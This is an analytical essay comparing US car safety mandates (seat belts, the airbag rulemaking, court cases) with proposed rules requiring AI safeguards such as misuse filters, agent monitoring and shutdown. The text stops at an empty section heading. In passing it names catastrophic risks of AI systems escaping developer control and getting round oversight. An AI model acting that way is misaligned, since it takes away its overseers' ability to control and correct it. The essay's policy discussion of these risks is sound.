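# What the history of mandated vehicle safety features suggests about requiring safeguards in AI systems

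## How US vehicle safety standards are made, and which AI safeguards could be required

Federal rules require new cars sold in the United States to have seat belts, airbags, electronic stability control and backup cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces those rules under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Each rule is a safety mandate, a legal requirement that a product include a safety feature or pass a safety test before sale. Several US states and the European Union have now written requirements for artificial intelligence, and some advisers to legislators have cited cars as a precedent. How well that precedent applies to AI depends in large part on the legal system behind the car rules.

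### The 1966 Act

For most of the twentieth century, Americans blamed road deaths on bad driving. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of the airbag, describes the common belief that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already built cars as safe as they could. In the 1950s, doctors and engineers who studied crashes concluded that most deaths and serious injuries happened when the crash threw people against the inside of the car or out of it, and that a better car could prevent this whoever had caused the crash. Albaum writes that Congress acted largely because carmakers seemed to give the problem too little attention. Albaum, who was an insurance executive and a board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags, acknowledges not being neutral.

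The Act requires the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, to issue safety standards that meet three criteria, listed in *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), NHTSA's edition of the statute. A standard must be practicable, which courts have taken to cover cost as well as engineering. It must meet a need for safety, which the statute defines as protection against "unreasonable risk", so it need not eliminate every risk of death. It must also be stated in objective terms, so that two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result. For example, a standard can require a car to stop within a set distance from 60 miles an hour on a dry road, but it can't simply require good brakes. The result is usually a performance standard, which sets a required test result and leaves the design to the manufacturer.

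US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable safety standard and attach a permanent label saying so. No official approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. A maker may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards by testing cars and investigating complaints. In European countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Self-certification would be lax if the maker also chose the test, but the agency writes the test, anyone can buy a car and test it, and a failure can lead to a recall.

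Standards apply only to vehicles built on or after the date the rule takes effect, so a car legally built without airbags stays legal. The ban on selling noncompliant cars also stops applying once a buyer has taken the car home. For cars already on the road, the statute relies on recalls, in which a maker agrees or is ordered to fix a safety defect. A maker that learns of such a defect must tell NHTSA and the owners, then repair the car, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. The defect need not violate any standard, so a badly designed ignition switch can trigger a recall even if no rule mentions ignition switches.

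Some smaller provisions matter for the comparison with AI. A company that builds no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can apply for a temporary exemption on grounds of hardship, and a maker of any size can get one for up to 2,500 vehicles a year to try out a new safety feature that protects at least as well as the standard. Carmakers, dealers and repair shops may not knowingly disable a required device, though the ban does not cover the car's owner. A federal standard in force preempts, or displaces, any state rule on the same aspect of performance that is not identical to it. Under the law, meeting the federal standard does not by itself protect a maker from lawsuits, although courts have since read limits into that provision.

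### From proposal to court

The rule on quiet cars shows the usual steps. Electric and hybrid cars make little noise at low speed, so a blind pedestrian may not hear one coming. In January 2011 Congress told NHTSA to require an alert sound, though the agency can also start a rule on its own initiative or after a petition. The law, reprinted with the main statute in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Standards* (2018), gave NHTSA 18 months to begin the rule and 36 to finish it. It also required the agency to consult groups representing blind people, carmakers, engineering bodies and the Environmental Protection Agency, the last because a noise rule for cars can conflict with other noise rules.

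NHTSA published its proposal in January 2013. A proposal contains the draft text, the test procedure and an estimate of costs and benefits, and anyone may comment on it. The agency has to address the serious comments, since a court may later ask why it did not. Under presidential orders dating from 1981, agencies also send their significant rules to an office within the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the costs and benefits before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is. The 1966 Act does not require this review.

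The final rule on quiet cars came out in December 2016, almost three years after the deadline Congress had set. In a final rule, NHTSA gives its reasons and says when the standard takes effect. The default is between 180 days and one year after NHTSA issues the standard, but the agency can choose another date for good cause, and Congress can fix one. For quiet cars, Congress required a phase-in, a schedule under which a rising share of each maker's new vehicles must comply.

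A company that objects to a final rule can challenge it directly in a federal appeals court before the rule takes effect. Truck makers challenged a brake standard for heavy vehicles in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978, OpenJurist). The judges accepted that safety was to be "the overriding consideration" in writing standards, but they struck down the stopping-distance and anti-lockup requirements for trucks and trailers. The new braking equipment had proved unreliable on the road, so the standard was not practicable when it took effect.

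*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by Mashaw and Harfst, traces how defeats of this kind changed the agency over fifty years. Until about 1974, NHTSA mostly wrote standards, some of which demanded technology that carmakers had no plans to build. Courts reviewed those standards strictly and recalls leniently, so by the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing standards in favor of recalls. White House review and unsympathetic appointees kept rulemaking nearly dormant until about 2002. It then revived under orders from Congress, but the new rules mostly required features that carmakers were already putting into many or nearly all of their new cars, so the industry had little reason to sue. It is unclear how much these rules added, and Mashaw and Harfst suspect that some of the features would have become nearly universal anyway.

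Mashaw and Harfst cite a statistical study of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 that disputes the general slowdown. They also cite Senate testimony by the law professor Cary Coglianese that the data do not support the supposed shift from rules to recalls. They reply that counts across the whole government do not show what happens inside one agency. That seems fair for the character of the rules, which a count cannot capture, but less convincing for their number.

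### The value of a statistical life

To weigh a safety rule, an agency has to compare the deaths it would prevent with its costs in dollars. It uses the value of a statistical life, the dollar figure it assigns to preventing one expected death. The figure is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk and is not meant as the price of a particular person.

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million.

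Now suppose that a new sensor costs $40 a car and that Americans buy 15 million cars a year. A rule requiring it costs $600 million for each year's cars. If those cars, over their lifetimes, would kill 75 fewer people, the benefit is $750 million and the rule comes out $150 million ahead. At 55 lives it would lose $50 million. (A real analysis would add injuries and property damage, and would discount benefits that arrive years later.)

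The answer also depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose 60 percent of new cars would have had the sensor anyway, which is the voluntary adoption baseline. The rule then changes only the other 40 percent, so it costs $240 million and prevents 30 deaths, a benefit valued at $300 million. It still passes, but the net gain falls from $150 million to $60 million. A rule that requires what much of the industry already does can therefore seem worthwhile but achieve little.

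The arithmetic also works for AI. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of an incident killing 1,000 people from 2 percent to 1 percent would prevent ten expected deaths a year, worth $100 million at the same rate. NHTSA can estimate the 75 lives from crash records, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the 2 percent.

### Safeguards that a law could require

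An AI safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Some safeguards act on the system while it runs. A misuse filter checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks harmful content such as instructions for making a pathogen. Agent monitoring applies to AI that carries out tasks by itself. Software or a person reviews the record of its actions and flags suspicious ones. A shutdown mechanism lets the operator quickly stop every running copy of a system. Content marking puts a watermark or data tag into a generated image, recording or text so that others can tell a machine made it.

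Other safeguards are company practices. Weight security protects the model's parameters, the file of numbers that is effectively the model, from theft. Before release, testers look for dangerous abilities and try to break the filters. Under incident reporting, the company tells a public authority when something has gone wrong.

Federal car safety standards override state rules, but American laws on the most capable AI models have so far come from the states. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. The enacted text of California's law, SB 53, is in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the New York State Senate's text, the act's core duties follow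 California's almost word for word.

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws define a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

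The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The table gives the Act's requirements as adopted.

| Safeguard | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Not named; the framework describes the developer's own mitigations | Same as California | Not named; general duty to mitigate systemic risk |
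| Agent monitoring | Not named; the framework covers models that get round oversight in internal use | Same as California | Human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring |
| Means to halt a system | Not named | Not named | Stop function for high-risk systems |
| Weight security | The framework covers unreleased weights | Same as California | Direct duty to protect the model |
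| Testing before release | Published summary of risk assessments; no pass mark | Same as California | Evaluation, including adversarial tests; no pass mark |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Marking of generated content | Not in this law; a separate California law covers watermarks | Not in this law | Machine-readable marking |

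California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have changed the row on halting by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

None of these laws sets a performance requirement comparable to a maximum stopping distance for cars. A car company certifies its vehicles against a test that NHTSA wrote and the company cannot change, while a large AI developer in California or New York writes its own framework and must follow it. In New York, a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. But a developer can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

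The California legislature also noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 therefore closely resembles NHTSA's later rules, which extended the leading firms' practices to the rest. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether anyone could have written a proper test. AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument has some merit, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called methods for evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc", and a standard based on such methods would struggle to meet the 1966 Act's requirement for objective terms.

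Self-certification depends on an objective test for its credibility. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object to companies "checking their own homework" and want outside auditors with access to confidential information. Outsiders who assess AI companies today work mostly from public information and public products. That would be enough for a car, because the product on sale is the one being tested. But much of the risk from an AI company comes from models it uses only internally and from how well it protects its model weights, neither of which outsiders can test by buying a product. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They concede that the top two are not yet feasible.

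### The seat belt precedent

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, and published it in June 2025. SB 53 cites the report in its findings. The report offers seat belts as a case in which regulation and industry both did well, though it takes no position on any particular bill.

Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. The federal government required belts in all new cars in 1968, after nearly a decade of argument and despite opposition from the car industry. In a 1984 poll, 65 percent of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws. NHTSA estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a safety requirement need not damage a product. They argue that a belt does not stop a car from taking people where they want to go, and that belt laws did not make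 American carmakers less competitive or cars unaffordable.

They then concede three important differences between cars and AI. AI changes many times faster than cars did, so there isn't time for a debate lasting decades. A country can regulate the cars within its territory, but computing crosses borders. And people can reduce their own risk in a car by buckling up, but nobody can opt out of the effects of widely deployed AI on society.

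The point about borders seems to me the most serious. The vehicle statute works partly because cars have to arrive at a port, where officials can turn them away. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can enter the country without passing through a port. The point about opting out is weaker than it looks, because it applies to seat belts more than to cars in general. A backup camera, for example, protects a child behind the car, who didn't choose to buy the car.

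The condition that a safeguard "does not impair the main function" suits a seat belt better than a misuse filter. A filter works by refusing requests, and it will refuse some chemists whose requests are legitimate. Cars once had a safety device that interfered with their use in a similar way, an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the occupants had buckled up. The vehicle statute now forbids NHTSA to require it.

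Second, the story treats two different mandates as one. The 1968 rule required companies to install seat belts, while the laws that 65 percent of Americans opposed in 1984 required people to wear them. The 8,900 lives saved each year depend on both. For years after 1968, most Americans had belts in their cars but left them unbuckled, so safety officials became interested in the airbag, which would work without the occupant doing anything.

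## Airbags from first proposal to mandate, 1969 to 1991

In a survey from around 1970 that Albaum cites, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) observed more than 4,000 drivers of recent cars and found that 16 percent wore lap belts in large cities and 9 percent in small ones. Belts worked well for the people who used them. Volvo studied 28,000 crashes in Sweden and found no deaths below 60 miles an hour among people wearing its three-point belt, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12 miles an hour.

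Persuasion did very little to increase belt use. IIHS showed television messages about belts to half of a cable network's 13,000 subscribers, as often as a big advertiser would, and found no significant difference in belt use between the halves. In 1972 cars with a buzzer and warning light, 18 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 16 percent of drivers without them. Laws backed by fines worked much better. After the Australian state of Victoria made belt use compulsory in 1971, use in its metropolitan areas reached 75 percent, and deaths of car occupants there fell 24 percent over nine months. At least twelve American legislatures considered similar bills in 1972, but none passed one.

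William Haddon, the physician who first ran NHTSA, wanted cars to protect people without any action by the driver, as chlorinated water and pasteurized milk protect people who have never thought about them. Such a device in a car is called a passive restraint, and the airbag was the most promising candidate. A sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash and releases gas into a folded bag in front of the occupant. The bag must fill within about 40 milliseconds, the time an unbelted person takes to hit the inside of the car. An inventor applied for a patent on the idea in 1952, but no one made real progress on filling the bag that fast until the mid-1960s. In 1968 Eaton, Yale and Towne, a parts supplier, demonstrated a system to NHTSA.

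### A deadline that kept moving

In July 1969 NHTSA announced that it was considering requiring passive restraints by January 1, 1972. The notice's title, "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems", left little doubt that the agency had airbags in mind. But the 1966 Act called for performance standards, and later versions of the rule named no device. They limited the forces on a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash with no belt buckled by hand. An airbag could pass, and so in principle could an automatic belt, which wraps around the occupant when the door closes. Automatic belts drew little attention in 1969, but by 1981 whether the rule survived depended on them.

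Carmakers were cooperative at first. At a public meeting in August 1969, the three largest American companies supported airbags in principle but asked for more time to solve problems, including the danger to children close to the dashboard, which later proved real. Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag to the audience outside the hall, but it did not go off. General Motors (GM) was the most enthusiastic of the three and said in 1970 that it would make its "air cushions" standard on 1975 models. But every company wanted a later date than NHTSA proposed, and by November 1970 Ford was threatening to go to court.

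The Department of Transportation went on to issue about 60 notices on the subject, according to *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court case on whether the government could simply drop the requirement. The main changes of date follow.

| Decision | When passive restraints would become compulsory |
|---|---|
| July 1969, first notice | January 1972 |
| May 1970, proposal | January 1973 |
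| November 1970, first rule | July 1973, front seats |
| March 1971, revised rule | August 1973, front seats |
| February 1972, revised rule | August 1975 |
| 1975, extension | August 1976 |
| December 1976, Secretary Coleman | No date; a demonstration project instead |
| 1977, Secretary Adams | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 models for all cars |
| April 1981, Secretary Lewis | A year later for large cars |
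| October 1981, Secretary Lewis | No date; requirement dropped |
| July 1984, Secretary Dole | 10 percent of cars from September 1986, all cars from September 1989 |
| December 1991, Congress | Airbags in all cars from September 1997 and all light trucks from September 1998 |

### The White House meeting of 1971

The longest of the early delays began with an Oval Office meeting on April 27, 1971, when Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the chairman and the president of Ford, spent about half an hour with President Richard Nixon. Nixon's secret recording system taped the conversation. Henry Ford complained about pollution controls, and Iacocca about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon said he would see what he could do.

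John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic affairs adviser, attended the meeting. He testified under oath in 1994 that Nixon later told him to order John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, to stop the airbag rules and "to make sure that they didn't go into effect". Volpe defended the rule to Nixon in writing and then in person, but Nixon would not change his mind. According to Albaum, Nixon also wanted an aide to telephone the car executives from the meeting, tell them how impressed Nixon had been and ask for a political contribution.

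The department then negotiated with the companies. In October 1971 NHTSA proposed to let them postpone passive restraints until August 1975 if they fitted lap and shoulder belts with an ignition interlock. NHTSA cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because there was none. A White House aide, Peter Flanigan, told Nixon that the companies would publicly ask for a later date but had assured him that they found the rule "entirely acceptable". None of this appeared in the public record of the rulemaking. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued for the documents and lost.

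The evidence of White House interference is very strong for the delay, where memos and sworn testimony agree, but weaker for the interlock. Members of Congress later blamed the White House for the interlock too, but Albaum found no direct evidence that anyone there suggested it. Ford had promoted the idea repeatedly, and it most likely emerged from the bargaining as an interim measure.

### *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* and the test dummy

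Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and a group of importers had also gone to court. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit sided with NHTSA on nearly all the main questions of principle. The companies argued that the agency could require only devices that were already developed and ready to install. The court replied that this limit would let manufacturers set the pace of safety improvements, as they had before 1966. It held that NHTSA could require new technology, as long as it did not demand the impossible or put a company out of business. The agency could also prefer airbags to belts because so few people wore belts, even though belts worked better in rollovers.

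NHTSA lost because its rule did not specify the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The rule measured the forces on the dummy's head and chest, but it took the dummy's specifications from an engineering society's document written as a general guide for researchers. Those specifications allowed the neck to be stiff or floppy, which changed the force on the head. They also allowed chests that gave quite different readings and did not properly define how to build the head. Two laboratories could therefore crash the same car, using dummies that both met the specifications, and one could pass it while the other failed it. The majority concluded that the rule did not meet the 1966 Act's requirement of objective terms.

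NHTSA had called the test dummy the best available and promised not to penalize a company if its results differed from the agency's only because of differences between dummies. The judges thought this promise made matters worse, since somebody at NHTSA would have to decide what had caused the difference. They ruled that the government could not make companies invent a safety device and the instrument for testing it at the same time, and they told NHTSA to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a proper dummy. They also sent back the question of convertibles, which were unlikely to pass a rollover test without a roof.

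Judge William Miller dissented from the ruling on the test dummy. He argued that "objective" meant only "measurable", that the companies could refine the test as they developed the airbags, and that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that would save lives. His concern about delay is reasonable, though a company facing large penalties has some right to know in advance whether its car complies. The majority's approach would be awkward for AI, because an agency could not require a misuse filter better than any on the market until it had worked out the test itself.

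Fixing the dummy took eight months, ending in August 1973, when NHTSA adopted a model GM had helped develop. The ruling did more damage through its effect on GM's production plans. GM had planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags for the 1974 model year and a million for 1975, which would have provided the missing evidence of how airbags performed on the road. In June 1973 it said it couldn't meet the 1974 goal without a finalized test, and it cut the plans to 50,000 and 100,000. GM's enthusiasm was already fading, so the dummy may have been partly an excuse.

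### The interlock and its repeal

Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, which went on sale in the autumn of 1973. The interlock increased belt use. IIHS found that 44 percent of city drivers wore both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 8 percent in cars with only the buzzer and light. Surveys by GM and Ford found that 55 and 63 percent of drivers, respectively, used the shoulder belt.

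The interlock was also deeply unpopular. By October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it and estimated that over 98 percent were hostile. Newspapers reported that faulty interlocks had stranded drivers, dealers said they were losing sales, and owners had mechanics disconnect the device. Before production began, GM, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had all asked NHTSA to drop the interlock because they doubted its reliability. NHTSA had answered that these concerns were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' responsibility.

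In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to forbid the interlock requirement, after a debate about individual liberty and cars that would not start. The Senate also voted for the ban, 64 to 21, and President Gerald Ford signed it on October 28, little more than a year after the first interlock cars went on sale. The same law banned continuous warning buzzers and required the department to submit any rule that required more than belts to Congress, which then had 60 days to block it. Later that year Congress abolished the grants that rewarded states for passing belt laws.

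James Gregory, who ran NHTSA then, believed that the interlock had saved lives, and the belt counts suggest that he was right. It raised full belt use more than fivefold, and NHTSA estimated its price at about $100 a car, yet it didn't last two model years. It intruded every time someone started the car, including when a bag of groceries on the passenger seat set it off, whereas an airbag does nothing until a crash. Politicians drew a broader lesson from the interlock, though, and its memory influenced every decision on airbags for the next ten years.

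### General Motors' airbag cars

GM built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags in 1973. From the 1974 model year it offered them as an option on Cadillacs and on some Buicks and Oldsmobiles. By May 1975 it had sold only about 10,000 and was planning to stop offering them after the 1976 models. The company said it had spent $60 million and lost $250 on every system sold.

To explain the poor sales, GM surveyed 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles. Two thirds had been at least somewhat aware of the option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. More than half thought that airbags in all cars would be beneficial, but only 1 percent said they would have a great deal of interest at $300, compared with about a third at $100. IIHS called the surveys invalid, and research of this kind could be skewed. In a 1972 survey, Chrysler gave couples a sheet listing many disadvantages of airbags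 and few of seat belts, and 84 percent preferred belts. An earlier GM survey, which the company did not publish at the time, had found that about half of recent car buyers preferred airbags even after hearing the price.

Bad luck also contributed. GM offered the airbags only on large cars, and sales of those cars collapsed after the oil embargo of October 1973. Nader blamed GM's financial managers for stifling its engineers' work. It is unclear from the evidence how hard GM tried to sell the airbags.

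Much of the argument in these years was about how many people would wear belts. GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent of those killed if all of them had worn belts, while airbags alone would have saved 18 percent. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that campaigned for airbags, attacked both the method and the sample. Even on GM's figures, belts would save more lives than airbags only if more than about 58 percent of people wore them, assuming that people who crash wear belts as often as everyone else. Outside cars with interlocks, fewer than 10 percent of people wore the combined belt. NHTSA calculated in 1976 that the break-even point was 72 percent. GM, Ford and Chrysler had all told NHTSA in 1975 that they wanted belt laws instead of airbags, arguing that such laws could raise belt use enough, as they had in Australia.

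### Three secretaries, three decisions

Gregory recommended in April 1976 that the department require passive restraints for drivers by the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later. He admitted that the field evidence was the "Achilles heel" of the case. Airbags had deployed in only 89 crashes on the road, in which four people had died. Charles Kahane, a NHTSA analyst, calculated that this was more deaths than the agency's estimate of airbag effectiveness implied, whatever had caused them. In two of the four deaths, the crash had destroyed the passenger compartment. Gregory thought a larger trial would cost $50 million and take years, and was willing to proceed without it.

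In December 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's Secretary of Transportation, found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them. Instead, he proposed a demonstration project with up to 500,000 cars, meant to win people over before any mandate. George Eads, an economist on the White House's price stability staff, had been urging an experiment of about that size since 1975. With hindsight the plan looks sensible. Half a million cars would have provided data in place of guesses within a few years, and if the airbags had harmed people, far fewer would have been hurt than under a national rule.

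Brock Adams, Coleman's successor under President Jimmy Carter, called the experiment unnecessary within months of taking office, and it never took place. In 1977 he issued a new mandate, starting with large cars of the 1982 model year. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but later measurements did not support that figure. This time the rule survived at first, because an appeals court upheld it and Congress did not use its power to block it.

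Ronald Reagan then became president, with the American car industry in serious trouble. His Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, reopened the matter in February 1981, and in October NHTSA rescinded the requirement, ten months before it was due to take effect.

### Why the Supreme Court found the rescission arbitrary

NHTSA based its explanation on how carmakers planned to comply, not on whether airbags worked. In 1977 it had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in 40 percent. By 1981 the companies planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, nearly all of a kind that owners could detach once and leave detached. NHTSA said it could no longer be sure that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. It also said that the rule would cost about $1 billion, that the benefits might be minimal, and that people annoyed by a useless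 requirement might turn against safety rules in general.

Insurers sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982). The American Academy of Pediatrics and, more surprisingly, the United Auto Workers were among the groups that filed briefs against the rescission. The government and the carmakers' association appealed to the Supreme Court.

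Courts apply a lenient test to a decision of this kind. They ask whether it was "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, a decision passes if the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect that evidence to its choice. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own or invent reasons that the agency did not give. The carmakers wanted the even more lenient test that applies when an agency declines to write a rule in the first place. The Supreme Court refused. NHTSA had concluded in 1977 that the rule would save lives, so it had to explain why it changed course.

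The justices found the explanation inadequate mainly because NHTSA had ignored the obvious alternative. If the problem was that companies would choose detachable belts, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still believed were effective. As Justice Byron White wrote, "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option." The companies' lawyers argued that such a rule would have been a bad idea, partly because airbags were difficult to fit in small cars. White answered that the agency itself had given no reasons for rejecting the option.

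NHTSA had also failed to properly consider the continuous belt, which cannot be detached but spools out to let people leave the car. The agency had grouped it with the interlock as a device that forces people to comply, and feared the same public reaction. White pointed out that a continuous belt, unlike the interlock, does not stop anyone from driving. All nine justices agreed that the agency had to explain its decisions on the airbag and the continuous belt.

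The justices split five to four on whether NHTSA had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. Belt use had more than doubled in tests of cars with automatic belts, but the majority accepted that NHTSA could discount those results because the cars had interlocks and their owners had chosen the belts. The majority still thought the agency had overlooked that an automatic belt, unlike a manual one, protects people who forget about it. Inertia would therefore favor safety for the many people who wore belts only sometimes. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four who disagreed, found NHTSA's reasoning adequate and considered a change of administration a perfectly good reason to reappraise a rule.

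Rehnquist was right on that last point, to the extent that voters are entitled to a different policy. But the ruling required very little of NHTSA, which could still have rescinded the rule if it had rationally explained why it should not require airbags alone. The case established that a safety mandate is harder to remove than to avoid adopting, which in 1983 left the Reagan administration with a rule it did not want.

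### Secretary Dole's rule

Elizabeth Dole, Lewis's successor, settled the matter in July 1984 with a compromise. The Justice Department later told the Supreme Court that it required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in from September 1, 1986. At least 10 percent of each company's cars had to comply in the first year, 25 percent in the second, 40 percent in the third and all of them from September 1989. Companies could still choose between airbags and automatic belts.

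To encourage airbags, the rule counted a car as one and a half cars during the phase-in if something other than a belt protected the driver, which in practice meant an airbag. A company that built a million cars a year needed 100,000 complying cars in the first year if it used automatic belts, but only about 67,000 if it used driver airbags. Airbags were harder to engineer for the passenger side, and after a petition from Ford, NHTSA agreed in 1987 to let cars with a driver airbag keep an ordinary manual belt for the front passenger until September 1993.

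Under a provision of the rule that Albaum calls the "trapdoor", Dole would cancel the passive restraint requirement if, by April 1, 1989, states with two thirds of the American population had passed laws requiring people to wear belts. The laws had to meet conditions, such as a fine of at least $25. Carmakers had been asking for belt laws since the early 1970s but had put little political effort into getting them. Now that these laws could free them from a costly rule, they paid for campaigns in the state capitals. New York became the first state with a belt law in July 1984, and by 1989 most states had one. But many of the laws didn't meet Dole's conditions, so the requirement stayed in force.

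Insurers complained that Dole had given the industry a way out of the airbag requirement, but an appeals court let the rule stand in 1986. The rule may have done more good than its critics expected, because few cars had airbags in the late 1980s, while a belt law applied to every car at once, including old ones. This owed a good deal to luck, since the airbag requirement would have ended in 1989 if the states had written slightly stricter belt laws.

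### Chrysler's change of side and the 1991 statute

Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about airbags in 1971, was running Chrysler by the 1980s. In 1988 Chrysler began to make driver airbags standard on some models, and by the 1990 model year it had put them in every car it built in the United States. Iacocca appeared in the advertisements. By then carmakers had to install either airbags or automatic belts, which were awkward and disliked by many drivers. Albaum argues that airbags won out because customers believed they were safer. American carmakers dropped their opposition once airbags were helping to sell cars.

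Congress then required airbags specifically, in a clause of a large transportation law enacted in December 1991. NHTSA had never quite been able to do this. The clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use*, required airbags for both the driver and the front passenger, together with lap and shoulder belts, in 95 percent of each company's cars built from September 1996 and in all of them a year later. For pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, the requirement was 80 percent from September 1997 and 100 percent from September 1998. A company that ran short of parts through no fault of its own could get a temporary exemption if it promised to recall the cars and install the missing airbags. Each car had to carry a label until the airbags were installed.

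The statute departed from the usual performance standard, and Congress was evidently uneasy about that, because it added that the section was not a precedent for other vehicle standards. The statute also required owner's manuals to say that an airbag supplements seat belts and does not replace them. In 1970 NHTSA had dropped belts from the passive restraint rule, partly because it thought they might interfere with the airbags.

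### Did airbags need a mandate?

Albaum's history supports the view that airbags would have disappeared without federal regulation. By 1975 the only company selling them was about to stop, and Ford and Chrysler had no plans to start. The suppliers had stopped production work, and most had also stopped investing in research. Allied Chemical told NHTSA that it did not expect to produce airbags in meaningful numbers without a federal mandate, because nothing else would make carmakers place large orders. When a new part costs hundreds of dollars at a volume of ten thousand, companies are unlikely to make ten million and learn what it would cost at that scale.

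*Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, a 1995 article by the economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston, instead credited consumer demand with the spread of airbags. For the 1991 statute, the timing supports this view. Chrysler had airbags in all its American-built cars before Congress acted, and its rivals were under pressure to match a feature that was selling. The statute set final deadlines for a change already under way, and mostly extended airbags to the passenger side, to light trucks and to the companies that would have held out longest.

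Demand in 1990 is weaker evidence against the 1984 rule. Buyers in 1990 were choosing between a car with an airbag and a car with an automatic belt, because Dole's rule no longer allowed carmakers to provide drivers with only an ordinary manual belt. Nobody observed what people would have paid for an airbag when the alternative was the cheap belt they already knew. The closest test was GM's option in the mid-1970s, which failed, but at that point hardly anyone had met a person whose life an airbag had saved. Consumers may have valued airbags all along and lacked the information to know it. If so, the rule helped create the experience that later demand depended on.

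Europe looks like a cleaner comparison, since airbags spread quickly there without any rule requiring them. Albaum argues that European buyers wanted airbags because they had worked in the United States, which would make the American rule responsible for their spread on both continents. This is plausible but hard to check, and one fact fits it poorly. Mercedes-Benz began selling a driver airbag in Germany at the end of 1980, before any country's mandate had taken effect. It had told NHTSA in 1975 that it was developing a steering-wheel airbag to supplement a better belt, which is close to the system every car has now. An American mandate had been pending for a decade by 1980 and must have influenced the work, but it's difficult to believe that Mercedes would have dropped the idea if NHTSA had given up.

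Without the American rules, airbags would more likely have survived as an expensive feature on a few luxury cars than disappeared. They would probably have spread to ordinary cars later than they did, perhaps by years, though nobody knows how much later. Electronic features on cars have often spread this way without a mandate, but airbags are harder to sell than most because buyers hope never to need them.

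Mashaw and Harfst argue from the airbag's history that letting the industry set the timetable may well have caused deaths. But the mandates that NHTSA kept postponing would have put 1970s airbags in cars whose occupants mostly rode unbelted, often with children in the front seat. The number of lives lost to the delay therefore depends on how those airbags would have affected small passengers.

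## Airbag injuries and the redesign that followed

Airbags spread quickly once carmakers began to advertise them. Albaum reports that 27 percent of new cars had a driver airbag in the 1990 model year, and that by 1995 about 90 percent had airbags for both the driver and the front passenger. Reports followed of people killed by airbags in minor crashes. NHTSA confirmed the first such death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993, according to its 2010 review, *Special Crash Investigations*. By January 1, 2009, when the agency stopped issuing regular counts, it had confirmed the deaths of 296 people, 191 of them children.

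### How airbags killed people

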